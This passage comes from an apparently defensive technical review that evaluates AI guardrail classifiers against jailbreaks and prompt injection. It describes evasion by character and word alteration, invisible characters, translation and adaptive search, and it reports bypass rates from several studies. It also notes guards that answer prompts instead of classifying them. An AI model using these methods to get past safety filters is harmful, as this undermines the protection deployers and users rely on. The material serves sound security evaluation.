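The tenth model, a community version of Llama Guard, scored 38.0% across all the prompts. Young suspects that the guards have overfitted to public prompts, possibly through contamination, and recommends judging them mainly by how little their scores drop on unseen prompts.

The drops in accuracy are hard to compare because about 62% of the public prompts are harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones. A guard that lets nearly everything through therefore loses accuracy on the new set even if it catches the same share of attacks. This seems to explain almost all of Llama Guard 3 8B's 26-point drop. By Young's totals, it caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, depending on how it handled the ten harmless new prompts.

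The same calculation puts Granite Guardian 3.2 5B at about 50% on both sets. Qwen3Guard did get worse, catching about 90% of the harmful public prompts but only 29% to 36% of the new ones.

Judging guards by how much their accuracy drops on new prompts can also reward bad ones. A program that flagged every prompt would score 62% on the public set and 93% on the new set, so it would beat every guard on Young's preferred measure. It would also classify 65% of all 1,445 prompts correctly, a higher share than seven of the ten guards achieved. Qwen3Guard had the largest drop but was still more accurate on the new prompts than four of the other guards. For a buyer worried about unfamiliar attacks, the share of new attacks caught is more useful, together with the false-alarm rate.

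### Contamination or harder prompts

Qwen3Guard's 57-point drop is too large to be chance. Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 points for the new set, which has only 145 prompts. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B's drop of 6.5 points is smaller than that margin.

The cause is less clear, because the new prompts differ from the public ones in other ways besides being new. Young wrote them and acknowledges that this may have favoured styles expected to succeed. Some are also ambiguous, such as a customer's request to return an item late because of a death in the family, and a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed. Passing both is arguably correct. The first breaks a shop's returns policy at most, which none of Llama Guard's 14 categories covers, and the second is a sensible safety question that Young classes as a boundary case.

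The people who labelled the new prompts agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). This shows that they applied the same rule, but the guards' makers may never have intended to enforce it.

The public jailbreaks were also hard. Averaged over all the guards, 57% of verdicts on the largest jailbreak collection were wrong, so most guards show little sign of having memorised it. Qwen3Guard may have memorised it, or it may have learned the style of public jailbreaks without seeing those particular ones. A tester could separate these explanations by writing new prompts in the style of the old ones. If Qwen3Guard failed on the new prompts, contamination would be much more likely. Young didn't run this test and says that contamination remains unproven.

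### Verdicts the software couldn't read

The test software may have caused some of the errors in Young's study. It instructed each guard to classify the prompt, allowed up to 128 tokens of output, and used a set of rules to find a verdict in the answer. Answers without a recognisable verdict seem to have counted as errors.

Unreadable verdicts matter most for Granite Guardian 3.2 5B. Young reports that it caught 49.9% of the harmful prompts and allowed 12.5%. The other 37.6% apparently produced no readable verdict. Of the harmful prompts that did, it caught 80%. The missing verdicts make its small drop even less informative, and may explain why it came seventh out of ten here but third on GuardBench. IBM Research says the model can state how certain it is, and this extra text might have kept the rules from reading its verdicts.

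Young also found that 11.1% of this model's responses, and 13.6% of Nemotron's, were attempts to answer the prompt rather than judge it. Young calls this a "helpful mode" jailbreak and warns that the guard itself becomes a source of harmful text. In most applications the customer never sees the guard's output, so the practical problem is the missing verdict. The application must then either block the message, which also blocks harmless customers, or let it through, which also lets attacks through.

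Answers that the testing software could not read explain little of Llama Guard's poor results. The community version caught 4.5% of the harmful prompts and allowed 88.1%, so it would have caught only about 12% even if every unreadable answer had meant "unsafe". Young gives no such breakdown for Llama Guard 3 8B, which caught 21.8%. But Meta designed the 8B and 1B versions to answer in the same format, and the software could read enough of the 1B version's answers to credit it with catching 57.6%.

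The kind of attack probably matters more. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) found that Llama Guard 3 8B caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks. At those rates it would catch about 38% of Young's harmful public prompts, most of which are jailbreaks. The rest of the difference could arise because Young gave the guard its instruction as a system prompt, which Llama Guard's template has no place for, according to Fomin. This explanation is uncertain, because the accuracy of the smaller Llama Guard 3 1B varied by only 3.3 points across the seven prompt styles Young tried.

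### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, tested for unfamiliar attacks without writing any. The study uses 18 existing datasets with about 105,000 samples, 47% of them attacks, and trains a simple detector on them. The detector reads the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes a text. At the end of the user's message there are 4,096 of these numbers, h₁ to h₄₀₉₆. The detector multiplies each by a learned weight, adds them up and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1:

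score = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆ + b)

Here b is a constant and σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

The usual way to test such a detector is to shuffle all the samples together, cut them into five parts, train on four parts and test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has had its turn. The detector never sees the exact test items in training, but it sees thousands of others from the same datasets. Leave-one-dataset-out testing prevents this:

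1. Set aside one whole dataset, such as a collection of office emails.
2. Train a fresh detector on all the other datasets.
3. Use it to score every item in the dataset that was set aside.
4. Repeat with each dataset in turn, then pool the scores.

Fomin measured the results by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The detector's AUC was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 in the leave-one-dataset-out test, so the share of pairs it ranked wrongly rose about 22-fold, from 0.4% to 8.8%. For detectors built on three other language models, AUC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

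Six of the datasets come with official test items, which allows a comparison of accuracy for each:

| Dataset | Accuracy with the rest of the dataset in training | Accuracy with the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and injections) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and role-play) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (office emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
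| deepset (injections) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (context manipulation) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns use different samples, so the differences are approximate. Mosscap is especially relevant to PINT because Lakera published it and Fomin combined it with entries from Gandalf. Fomin's detector scored about 20 points higher on Mosscap after training on other entries from the same source. This doesn't measure how much Lakera Guard gains on PINT, but it shows that a promise not to train on the exact test items offers less assurance than it seems to, because training on similar entries can also raise the score.

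### How a classifier learns to recognise the dataset

All of the Enron emails are harmless, so a detector trained on some of them can learn to treat anything resembling an Enron email as safe. It will then classify nearly all the others correctly without checking for an attack. When the Enron emails are left out of the training data, the detector's false-alarm rate on them rises from 0.8% to 17.4%, probably because nearly all the remaining training emails contain attacks.

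A classifier can easily learn to label a text by recognising its dataset. After Fomin merged two datasets that share a source, six of the remaining 17 contained only attacks and five contained only harmless items, so for those 11, recognising the dataset was enough to know the label. Fomin trained a second classifier to name the dataset that a text came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 5.6% for guessing.

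Fomin also looked for the shortcuts themselves. For this, a sparse autoencoder, a tool that turns activations into features that should each stand for one concept, supplied the detector's inputs. Fomin compared each feature's weight w in the full detector with its weights after leaving out each dataset in turn:

retention = the smallest value of (weight without dataset i ÷ weight with all datasets)

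A feature with a retention near 1 is equally useful whichever dataset is left out. A value near zero or below means the feature's usefulness depended on one dataset. Fomin counted features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts, and 14 of the 50 most influential features (28%) qualified. That share depends heavily on the cut-off, falling to 14% at 0.3 and rising to 56% at 0.7.

But the shortcuts may not explain the whole loss. When Fomin removed those 14 features, average AUC changed by only 0.1 points, because other features took over their role. The loss also appears in datasets that mix attacks with harmless items, where recognising the dataset doesn't reveal the label, and it averages 12.5 points of accuracy across five of them. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and the best gained 0.7 points.

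Leave-one-dataset-out testing can overestimate how well a detector handles unseen attacks when two datasets are similar. AdvBench and HarmBench, for example, both consist of harmful requests. The detector classified 71.1% of their items correctly when one of the two datasets was still in its training data, but only 44.6% when both were left out.

*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) reports a more hopeful result, with small classifiers doing well on datasets new to them and beating some larger, more expensive guardrails. The two findings can both be true, because a detector can lose accuracy on unfamiliar data and still beat its rivals there. Gate AI lost under three F1 points on held-out benchmarks, which also looks smaller than the loss for Fomin's detector.

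### Released detectors on the same datasets

Fomin ran several released detectors on the same collection of datasets without retraining them. Their developers may have trained them on some of these datasets, so the results could overstate the detectors' performance.

| Detector | Harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Injections in outside content caught | Password extraction caught | False alarms |
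|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100.0% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% | 3.0% |
| Protect AI v2 | 0.0% | 73.6% | 8.0% | 100.0% | 4.2% |
| Deepset v2 | 99.8% | 96.6% | over 99.9% | 100.0% | 82.4% |

Protect AI's detector, like Prompt Guard, isn't built to catch harmful requests, so its 0% score on them is not a defect, but its 8% on injections in outside content is a weakness. The perfect scores on password extraction are suspicious because every item in that dataset begins with the same system prompt, which contains a password and an instruction not to reveal it. A detector that reacts to this shared text would flag every item regardless of what the attacker wrote, and the dataset has no harmless items that would reveal the error.

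Deepset's detector catches nearly every attack because it flags nearly every input. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* reports a similar result, with every injected email caught but a precision of only 64%. In that test, the attacks were emails and the harmless items came from WildGuard's collection, so a detector could do well partly by telling emails from other prompts.

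At equal false-alarm rates, the activation detector caught more injections in outside content than Llama Guard but fewer than Prompt Guard 2, according to Fomin's figures. Fomin claims that it beats both. At Llama Guard's false-alarm rate of 3.0%, the activation detector caught 60.4% of these injections and Llama Guard caught 27.4%. At Prompt Guard 2's rate of 0.4%, the activation detector caught 20.5% and Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3%.

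### Confidence in missed attacks

A missed attack does less damage if the detector gave it an uncertain score, because the application can send uncertain cases to a person. This works only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 10% of the texts it scores at 0.1 are attacks. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested whether detectors are calibrated on unfamiliar attacks.

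Biswas used Protect AI's detector and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2. For each, Biswas chose the threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in deepset and kept it for every other test. The detectors then missed these shares of the attacks:

| Attacks | Protect AI v2 | Prompt Guard 2 86M | Prompt Guard 2 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injections in deepset | 55% | 53% | 84% |
| Jailbreaks | 14% | 1% | 8% |
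| Harmful content planted in a document | 65% | 22% | 90% |
| Harmless-looking instructions planted in a document | 69% | 69% | 97% |

The last row covers instructions that change what the model does without mentioning anything harmful, such as telling it to answer in another language. These detectors seem to respond mainly to harmful wording, so there is little in such instructions for them to detect.

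Prompt Guard 2 86M caught 99% of jailbreaks in Biswas's test but 48.5% in Fomin's. The two tests used different collections and settings. At Biswas's threshold, the model flagged 17% of the harmless prompts in the jailbreak collection, while at Fomin's setting it flagged 0.4% of harmless items.

For each missed attack, Biswas subtracted the detector's score from 1 to get its confidence that the text was harmless. This confidence averaged between 0.99 and 1.00 for every kind of attack with enough misses to measure. An application that sends only uncertain cases to a human reviewer would therefore send almost none of these missed attacks.

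This result follows partly from the thresholds, which were between 0.004 and 0.028. A missed attack must score below the threshold, so the detector's confidence that it is benign has to be at least 97%, and for Prompt Guard 2 86M at least 99.6%. Biswas acknowledges this and adds that the missed attacks typically scored between 0.001 and 0.007, so most weren't borderline. The scores are stronger evidence of this for Protect AI's detector, which had the highest threshold, than for Prompt Guard 2 86M.

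A standard calibration check can hide these misses. It groups texts by score, compares each group's average score with its actual share of attacks, and averages the differences. Prompt Guard 2 86M had an error of 0.062 on the documents with harmful content, but only 60 of the 838 documents contained attacks, so a detector that scored everything at zero would have had an error of 0.072. On the attacks alone, the error was 0.907 because their average score was about 0.09. Although the scores were poor as probabilities, they were still useful for separating attacks from harmless documents, and the detector caught 78% of the attacks because its threshold was so low.

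They were much less useful for the harmless-looking instructions. Biswas reset each threshold to give 1% false alarms on the documents themselves, and the three detectors then missed between 96% and 100% of the attacks. Their scores for attacks and harmless documents overlapped too much for any threshold to work well. Biswas also asked Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, to judge the same texts. It missed 80% of these attacks at its original threshold, but its AUC was 0.91 and its false-alarm rate only 0.1%. Lowering its threshold would therefore be enough to catch many more attacks, whereas the three detectors need better training. These results rest on 150 attacks from one dataset, so the exact rates may not hold for other data.

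### Tests run by vendors

Many published comparisons come from companies that sell one of the products. Lakera advertises a score of 97.7% on PINT, a test it wrote itself, under the words "Best Prompt Defense". Constellation Network reports that Gate AI ranks first on eight of 16 benchmarks when compared with its competitors' published scores.

In *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) of Beijing Caizhi Tech compare DKnownAI Guard with three products they call competitors: Bedrock Guardrails, Azure Content Safety and Lakera Guard. They use human labels to decide which texts are dangerous, which is better than using another guard's verdicts. But the labels still reflect a particular set of rules, and a company's own product has an advantage if its developers followed the same ones. The test covers both attacks on AI agents and requests for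 harmful content. The products weren't all built for both, so an overall ranking would depend on how much of each the test contains.

Two vendors' tests of Bedrock Guardrails gave very different results. It scored 92.8% on Lakera's PINT but caught 5.7% of attacks on GuardionAI's leaderboard, *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages*. GuardionAI's own product ranked first on that leaderboard, catching 84.6% of attacks, but it also flagged 16.3% of harmless items, compared with 0.3% for Bedrock. The two tests use different languages and attacks, and PINT's score includes harmless items handled correctly, while the 5.7% covers only attacks. AWS may also have changed the service between the tests.

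The second version of Protect AI's detector scored 91.6% on PINT, but it caught 45% of deepset's attacks in Biswas's test and 8% of injections in outside content in Fomin's. Updates can't explain these differences, because the detector is a fixed file that anyone can download. PINT's published categories don't include a separate one for injections planted in documents, so a high PINT score is weak evidence that a detector catches them.

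The measures that independent testers choose also affect which guardrail ranks first. *SoK* (2025) ranks guardrails by the average of five measures: how often attacks succeed, how often they pass the guardrail, false alarms, added delay and memory use. Prompt Guard ranked first, although its results suggested gaps in detection. It is a small, fast model, which helps its score on two of the five measures, delay and memory use.

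*BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison that includes Lakera Guard, Llama Guard 4 and Prompt Guard 2, lists each system's version or policy and the service that ran it, so other people can repeat the test. It lists the default policy for Lakera Guard, so a customer who has changed that policy would need to run the test again.

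## Evasion by altering the text

A tester can alter the text of an attack that a filter catches so that the filter no longer detects it but the model can still interpret the request. The tester can change or add single characters, replace words with others of similar meaning, or translate the request into another language. Comparing results for the same attack before and after the change avoids a problem with Young's new prompts, where a lower score could simply mean that the prompts were harder. The same alterations can hide personal data from a personal-data filter.

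### Why the filter and the model can disagree

A guard model and a language model each use their own tokeniser to split text into tokens. A tokeniser keeps common words whole and breaks unfamiliar strings into fragments. A misspelt "refund" might therefore reach the guard as three or four fragments that were rare in its training data. If the guard learned to associate whole words with attacks, these fragments give it little evidence of one.

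The language model usually handles altered text better than the guard does because it is much larger and learned from far more text, including misspellings. In *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) gave language models text with many typos, shuffled letters or large numbers of invisible characters. Many models still performed well, even on text that people could hardly read. A guard as large as the model might also handle such text, but it would slow down every request.

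### Six detectors and twenty alterations

The most detailed test of altered text comes from Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*. They tested six detectors on 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks, using twelve character-level methods and eight word-level ones. The results for three of the detectors include these averages:

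| Detector | Attacks | Alteration | Average bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield | Injections | Character-level | 71.98% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | Jailbreaks | Character-level | 60.15% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | Injections | Character-level | 70.44% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | Jailbreaks | Character-level | 73.08% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | Injections | Word-level | 2.76% |
| Protect AI v2 | Injections | Character-level | 20.26% |

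On average, Protect AI v2 looks by far the strongest against character-level changes, but one of the twelve methods got every injection past it. The other eleven had an average success rate of about 13%. An attacker who knows which method works can use only that one, so the average understates the risk from that attacker.

The detectors rank differently when words are altered instead of characters. Prompt Guard let through about 70% of injections with altered characters but only 2.76% with altered words (roughly 13 of the 476), so a tester who tried only word substitution would have judged it robust. The difference is probably because a substituted word is still an ordinary word that the tokeniser keeps whole, and the rest of the attack is unchanged.

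Word-level methods estimate which words most influence the detector's verdict, then change those words. The estimate is harder to make for a hosted service because attackers can't see how it reaches its verdict. Hackett and colleagues found that estimates made on a detector they could inspect raised the success rate of attacks on detectors they couldn't. Keeping a detector secret therefore protects it less if a similar one is public.

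An earlier test by Mindgard, the security company where the researchers work, also found that the effect of word changes depends on the filter. Mindgard's *Bypassing Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* reports that word-level changes cut detection by only 5% to 13% for Prompt Shield, but by up to 58% for Microsoft's separate harmful-content filter. Character-level changes cut the harmful-content filter's detection by 83% to 100%.

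Llama Guard also seems vulnerable to altered characters. *SelfGrader* (2026), which proposes a rival guard, reports that, by its measure, text passed Llama Guard an average of 90.48% of the time under one character-level alteration. Results for another guard, SelfDefend, changed little under the same alteration. The alteration can't account for all of the 90.48%, however, because Llama Guard 3 8B missed about 71% of jailbreaks in Fomin's test, where the tester made no deliberate alterations.

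### What the bypass rates count

Hackett and colleagues' figures don't show whether bypasses include attacks that the detector had already missed, so the denominator is again unclear. Protect AI v2 missed 15.85% of unaltered injections. If those misses counted as bypasses, the bypass rate should be at least 15.85%, yet eleven of the twelve character-level methods averaged about 13%.

One explanation is that some alterations made the detector more likely to flag an injection. In Mindgard's earlier test, one character-level method increased Prompt Shield's detection by 12.32%. The other explanation is that the researchers left out attacks the detector had already missed before they were altered. Mindgard did this for Prompt Shield in the earlier test, counting a success only when the verdict changed from "jailbreak" to "benign". If the same rule applied to Protect AI v2, about a third of all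 injections got past it on average, rather than a fifth. This estimate is approximate because the detection figures for unaltered injections are consistent with a set of 650 items, while the bypass rates are consistent with a set of 476.

The jailbreak results are also less precise than the two decimal places they are reported to. There are only 78 jailbreaks, so each one changes a method's bypass rate by 1.3 points, and a rate of 73% has a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 82%. Averaging over twelve methods reduces the uncertainty somewhat, but every method uses the same 78 prompts, so the average doesn't show how other jailbreaks would fare. The 13-point gap between Prompt Guard and Prompt Shield on jailbreaks is weak evidence that either is better. The much larger gap between Prompt Guard and Protect AI v2 on 476 injections is hard to explain by chance.

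Mindgard's main product is an automated security testing platform, so it benefits commercially when guardrails look weak, but it has less reason to favour one detector over another than the guardrail vendors in the last section. Hackett and colleagues presented the work at a research workshop on language-model security in August 2025.

### Whether altered attacks still work on the model

A bypass rate measures how often attacks get past the detector, but an attack that gets past can still fail if the model can't interpret the altered text. Hackett and colleagues say that their methods evade detection "while maintaining adversarial utility", meaning that the altered text still works as an attack, but bypass rates alone don't establish this.

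Other studies suggest that the effect of altering text depends on the alteration and the model. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven language models, but not outside filters. Four of the models gave no harmful answers to direct requests, but all seven gave some when the requests were disguised by methods including unusual characters, ciphers and foreign languages. The measured rates depended heavily on how the answers were judged. Replacing a rule-based judge with one that assessed content lowered the overall attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B from 40.8% to 18.4%.

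*Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution* (2026) measured how often a small language model (8 billion parameters) obeyed injections in retrieved web pages. The model obeyed 43% of those in plain visible text, 20% of those with look-alike letters and 1% of those with invisible characters. If a filter caught 90% of the plain injections and none of those with invisible characters, the plain ones would get past it a tenth as often but still succeed more often, at 4.3% compared with 1%.

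The 1% figure may not hold for larger models. With a simple defensive prompt and the same 1,000 queries, a 70-billion-parameter model followed 59.1% of injections overall, compared with 30.9% for the small model.

### Cleaning the text before the check

The most direct defence is normalisation, which converts text to a standard form before it reaches the filter. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, often has several versions of the same letter, such as the wide Latin letters used in Japanese typesetting. Normalisation replaces these variants with the ordinary letter and can also remove invisible characters, so the filter receives text closer to what it was trained on.

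*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) found that Unicode normalisation added less than 0.5% to processing time, though it can still miss some look-alike characters. Letters from different alphabets can look identical but are separate characters with legitimate uses. A shop that replaced every look-alike with a Latin letter would garble the names of its Greek and Russian customers.

Cleaning can also repair an attack. The retrieval test with the small model shows this clearly. Its cleaning step normalised the characters and removed text from parts of a web page that visitors don't see. The figures are the share of injections that the model obeyed:

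| Where the injection was | No defence | Cleaning | Filter alone | Combined defences and filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain visible text | 43% | 40% | 22% | 25% |
| Hidden parts of the page | 26–38% | 0–1% | 8–35% | 0–1% |
| Look-alike letters | 20% | 17% | 8% | 9% |
| Invisible characters | 1% | 32% | 0% | 7% |

Cleaning almost eliminated injections in hidden parts of the page, but it raised the success rate of those with invisible characters from 1% to 32%, probably because the model could now read them. Adding a filter that checked the text lowered this rate to 7%, and to 4% at a stricter threshold. An application that cleans text therefore needs to check the cleaned version before the model receives it. Cleaning had little effect on injections with look-alike letters, and most of the reduction there came from the filter.

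Another option is to treat the alteration itself as a warning sign. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes counting the characters per token. A 40-character sentence that a tokeniser splits into 10 tokens has four characters per token. If an altered version of about the same length splits into 25 tokens, the ratio falls to about 1.6, and the filter can flag the text without analysing its meaning. This method would probably also flag harmless text that splits into short pieces, such as order numbers, program code and languages that the tokeniser handles badly. Testers would need to measure these false alarms separately.

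### What Meta and Microsoft changed

Hackett and colleagues tested the first Prompt Guard, and Meta has since changed the tokeniser and the training. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* says that the new tokeniser resists inserted spaces and fragmented tokens. Meta also trained the new model on examples from its own attacks on earlier versions. At a 1% false-alarm rate, recall on a private English test rose from 21.2% to 97.5%.

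Meta credits that improvement to a new training objective that discourages the model from being overconfident about harmless prompts. Meta gives no separate score for altered attacks, so the improvement doesn't show how well Prompt Guard 2 handles altered text. Biswas also found that the same model missed 53% of the injections in deepset, which is another reason not to expect 97.5% elsewhere.

One outside test of the newer software gave a much lower figure. Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer, tested LlamaFirewall, the Meta framework that includes Prompt Guard 2, on 100 injection attempts. According to Claremont Graduate University (2025), LlamaFirewall blocked about half. With 100 attempts, the 95% confidence interval is about 40% to 60%. Some attempts used invisible characters and others used different techniques, so the result isn't a bypass rate for altered text. Cyber Security News reports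 that Meta closed Trendyol's report as "informative" within a month and paid no reward.

The older results still matter to anyone who hasn't upgraded. Meta tells developers to move to Prompt Guard 2, but the Hugging Face record for the first version, *Prompt Guard 86M*, showed about 4.5 million downloads in September 2026. Automated systems may account for many of these, so the number of applications using it could be far smaller.

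Mindgard reported the weakness in the harmful-content filter to Microsoft in March 2024 and the one in Prompt Shield that June. Microsoft rated the issue moderate in severity, and Mindgard says stronger mitigations were in place by October 2024. Microsoft also says it regularly adds defences as new types of attack appear. The bypass rates of 71.98% and 60.15% are therefore poor estimates of how often attacks would succeed against the current service.

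Microsoft's documentation page *Prompt Shields* says the service detects "encoding attacks", including character transformations and ciphers, but gives no detection rates and warns that the service may miss attacks. A copy Microsoft published in 2024 already listed the same class, so customers can't tell from the listing whether detection has improved. To find out, a customer would have to repeat the test on the current service, including unaltered attacks and harmless messages as well as the altered attacks.

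### Changing the language

Cleaning the characters doesn't help against translation, because every word is already spelled correctly. Detection depends mainly on which languages were in the guard's training data. In *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) tested this for Meta. They machine-translated an English test set into eight other languages and ran both sizes of Prompt Guard 2 on it.

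The 86M model's AUC was 0.995 on the translated set, close to the 0.998 that Meta's model card gives for English. The 22M model's AUC fell from 0.995 in English to 0.942, which means it ranked harmless text above an attack in 5.8% of pairs, up from 0.5%. Chennabasappa and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' pretraining text. The 86M model started from a multilingual model, but no multilingual version of the 22M model's starting model was available.

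The practical loss could be greater than the AUC suggests. The first Prompt Guard had an English AUC of 0.987 but caught only 21.2% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. Meta doesn't publish recall at that false-alarm rate for the translated set, so a company can't tell how many foreign-language attacks the 22M model would catch at a strict threshold. Meta also ran the test itself on private data, and the machine-translated attacks may not resemble what a native speaker would write.

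Guards can also make the opposite error and flag harmless text. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), written by a guard's developers, describes a shortcut in which non-Latin script alone raises the "unsafe" score. Such a guard might catch more attacks in Thai only because it flags more Thai text, including harmless messages such as complaints about late parcels. A fair test therefore needs harmless messages in every language. The developers tested their guard on PolyGuardPrompts, a public set of about 29,000 pairs of prompts and replies in 17 languages, and warn that a guard can score well in English and much worse in other languages.

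Some configurations of language models are more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 configurations in ten languages, collected 1.9 million responses, and found this pattern in 22 of the configurations. Although its title mentions guardrails, it measured the models' own refusals rather than outside filters. Some extreme results came from severe mistranslations, which is a reason for native speakers to check the test prompts.

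A buyer can start by testing languages that a product's documentation doesn't list. Microsoft trained and tested Prompt Shields on eight languages, including Chinese and Japanese but not Hindi or Thai, while Meta evaluated Prompt Guard 2 on Hindi and Thai but not Chinese or Japanese. Neither list includes Turkish, the language of one of the injections that got past LlamaFirewall in Trendyol's test.

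## Evasion by an attacker who adapts to the filter

An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to how the filter behaves, and keeps trying until an attack works or the attempts run out. A test with a fixed list of attacks doesn't let the attacker learn from refusals. Filters that do well on such tests often do badly against adaptive attackers.

### What the attacker knows and wants

Some attackers have the filter's weights, the learned numbers inside it, and can calculate how a change to the text would move the score. Anyone can download the weights of Prompt Guard or Protect AI's detector for free. Other attackers can only send texts to the filter and read the scores, but they can still use these to judge whether a failed attempt came close. Someone typing into the online shop's chatbot usually sees only a reply or a refusal.

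The attacker's number of tries and goal also matter. A fraudster who wants one refund needs only one success, but someone seeking help with a long and dangerous chemical process needs many detailed answers, so a filter that blocks most of those answers may be enough.

Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a principle that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 writing on ciphers. Attackers can often buy or download the same product, and a company can't easily make a design secret again once it has leaked. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) also assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power. Breaking a good cipher would take more computation than anyone can deliver, and they argue that a filter that can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors has no comparable protection.

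Attackers can succeed more often when they know how a defence works. MELON, a defence against prompt injection, runs the model a second time on a hidden substitute task and compares its actions in the two runs. In a test with MELON protecting Llama 3.3 70B, an automated attacker succeeded 76% of the time when it knew nothing about the defence and 95% of the time when it knew the design.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of search

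Nasr and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve defences with adaptive attacks. Three defences add instructions to the prompt, three train the model further, four are filters, and two (including MELON) depend on something hidden from the attacker. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

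There were four kinds of attack. The first uses gradients, which show how each change to the text would affect the result and normally require access to the model's weights. The second trains a language model by reinforcement learning to write better attacks, and the third has a language model search for them without further training. In the fourth, people write the attacks. In all four, the attacker repeatedly proposes a text, scores the result and revises the text.

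For each defence, the researchers picked the methods they thought most likely to work and usually kept the benchmark its developers had used. The twelve rates are therefore a poor way to rank the defences, as the researchers acknowledge.

The four filters can be compared more fairly because they were all tested with the same automated search on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent uses tools for office and travel tasks and the attacker plants text in what the tools return. The automated attacker had up to 800 tries at each of 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. After each try, it received the filter's score and verdict and the agent's output.

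An attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the attacker's action, such as sending an email to a stranger. The rates are therefore end-to-end success, and the filters' bypass rates could be higher. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model:

| Filter | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search | Median tries to first success |
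|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

Nasr and colleagues summarise the adaptive search's success rates against Prompt Guard, Model Armor and Protect AI as above 90%, although two of the detailed figures are 90%. PIGuard, another open detector for prompt injection, did best. It stopped every fixed attack, but the adaptive search beat it in 71% of cases. With 80 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 61% to 80%, so PIGuard's lead over the other filters is probably real.

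PIGuard's lead came with many false alarms. The researchers measured their effect by the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed. With PIGuard or Protect AI's detector switched on, that share fell from 74% to 39%, a loss of almost half. The false-alarm rate per text could be much lower. If the filter checked five texts per task and one false alarm ruined the task, a rate of about 12% would be enough to cause this loss. That would still be far too high for most businesses, and adjusting the threshold to fix it would probably let more attacks through. Prompt Guard barely reduced the share of tasks completed, but it stopped almost no attacks.

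The agent's model matters as much as the filter. Against GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of cases both with no filter and with Prompt Guard. The rate fell to 56% with Model Armor and 49% with PIGuard. It was 81% with Protect AI, but that figure leaves out some cases because the filter mistook the secret the attacker wanted for an attack and removed it. The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a filter, so it couldn't have shown any difference between the filters.

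### A contest with over 500 people

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to plant text that would mislead an agent. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool use, but they didn't know which model they faced or whether a defence protected it.

People produced 123 successful injections against the filters without seeing a score, in what the researchers call the strictest setting. The number of successes is weak evidence of how hard it was to get past the filters.

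The success rates per submission are also hard to interpret, because one good idea could count as many successes. The contest rewarded the shortest successful text, so contestants kept submitting shorter versions of attacks that already worked. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a filter and 23.8% with Prompt Guard, but a filter is unlikely to help attackers that much.

People as a group did better than the automated search. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both groups attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the contestants, since hundreds of people could try each scenario and the search ran once. Three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

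Some of these successes must have been very rare. The researchers say that contestants beat every challenge, but they also list a success rate of 0.0% against GPT-5 in the scenario used to test Protect AI's detector. If both are right, the rate was rounded down and fewer than one submission in 2,000 worked. The rate was also 0.0% without the detector, so GPT-5 seems to account for most of the resistance to these attacks.

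### Rate limits, bans and hidden scores

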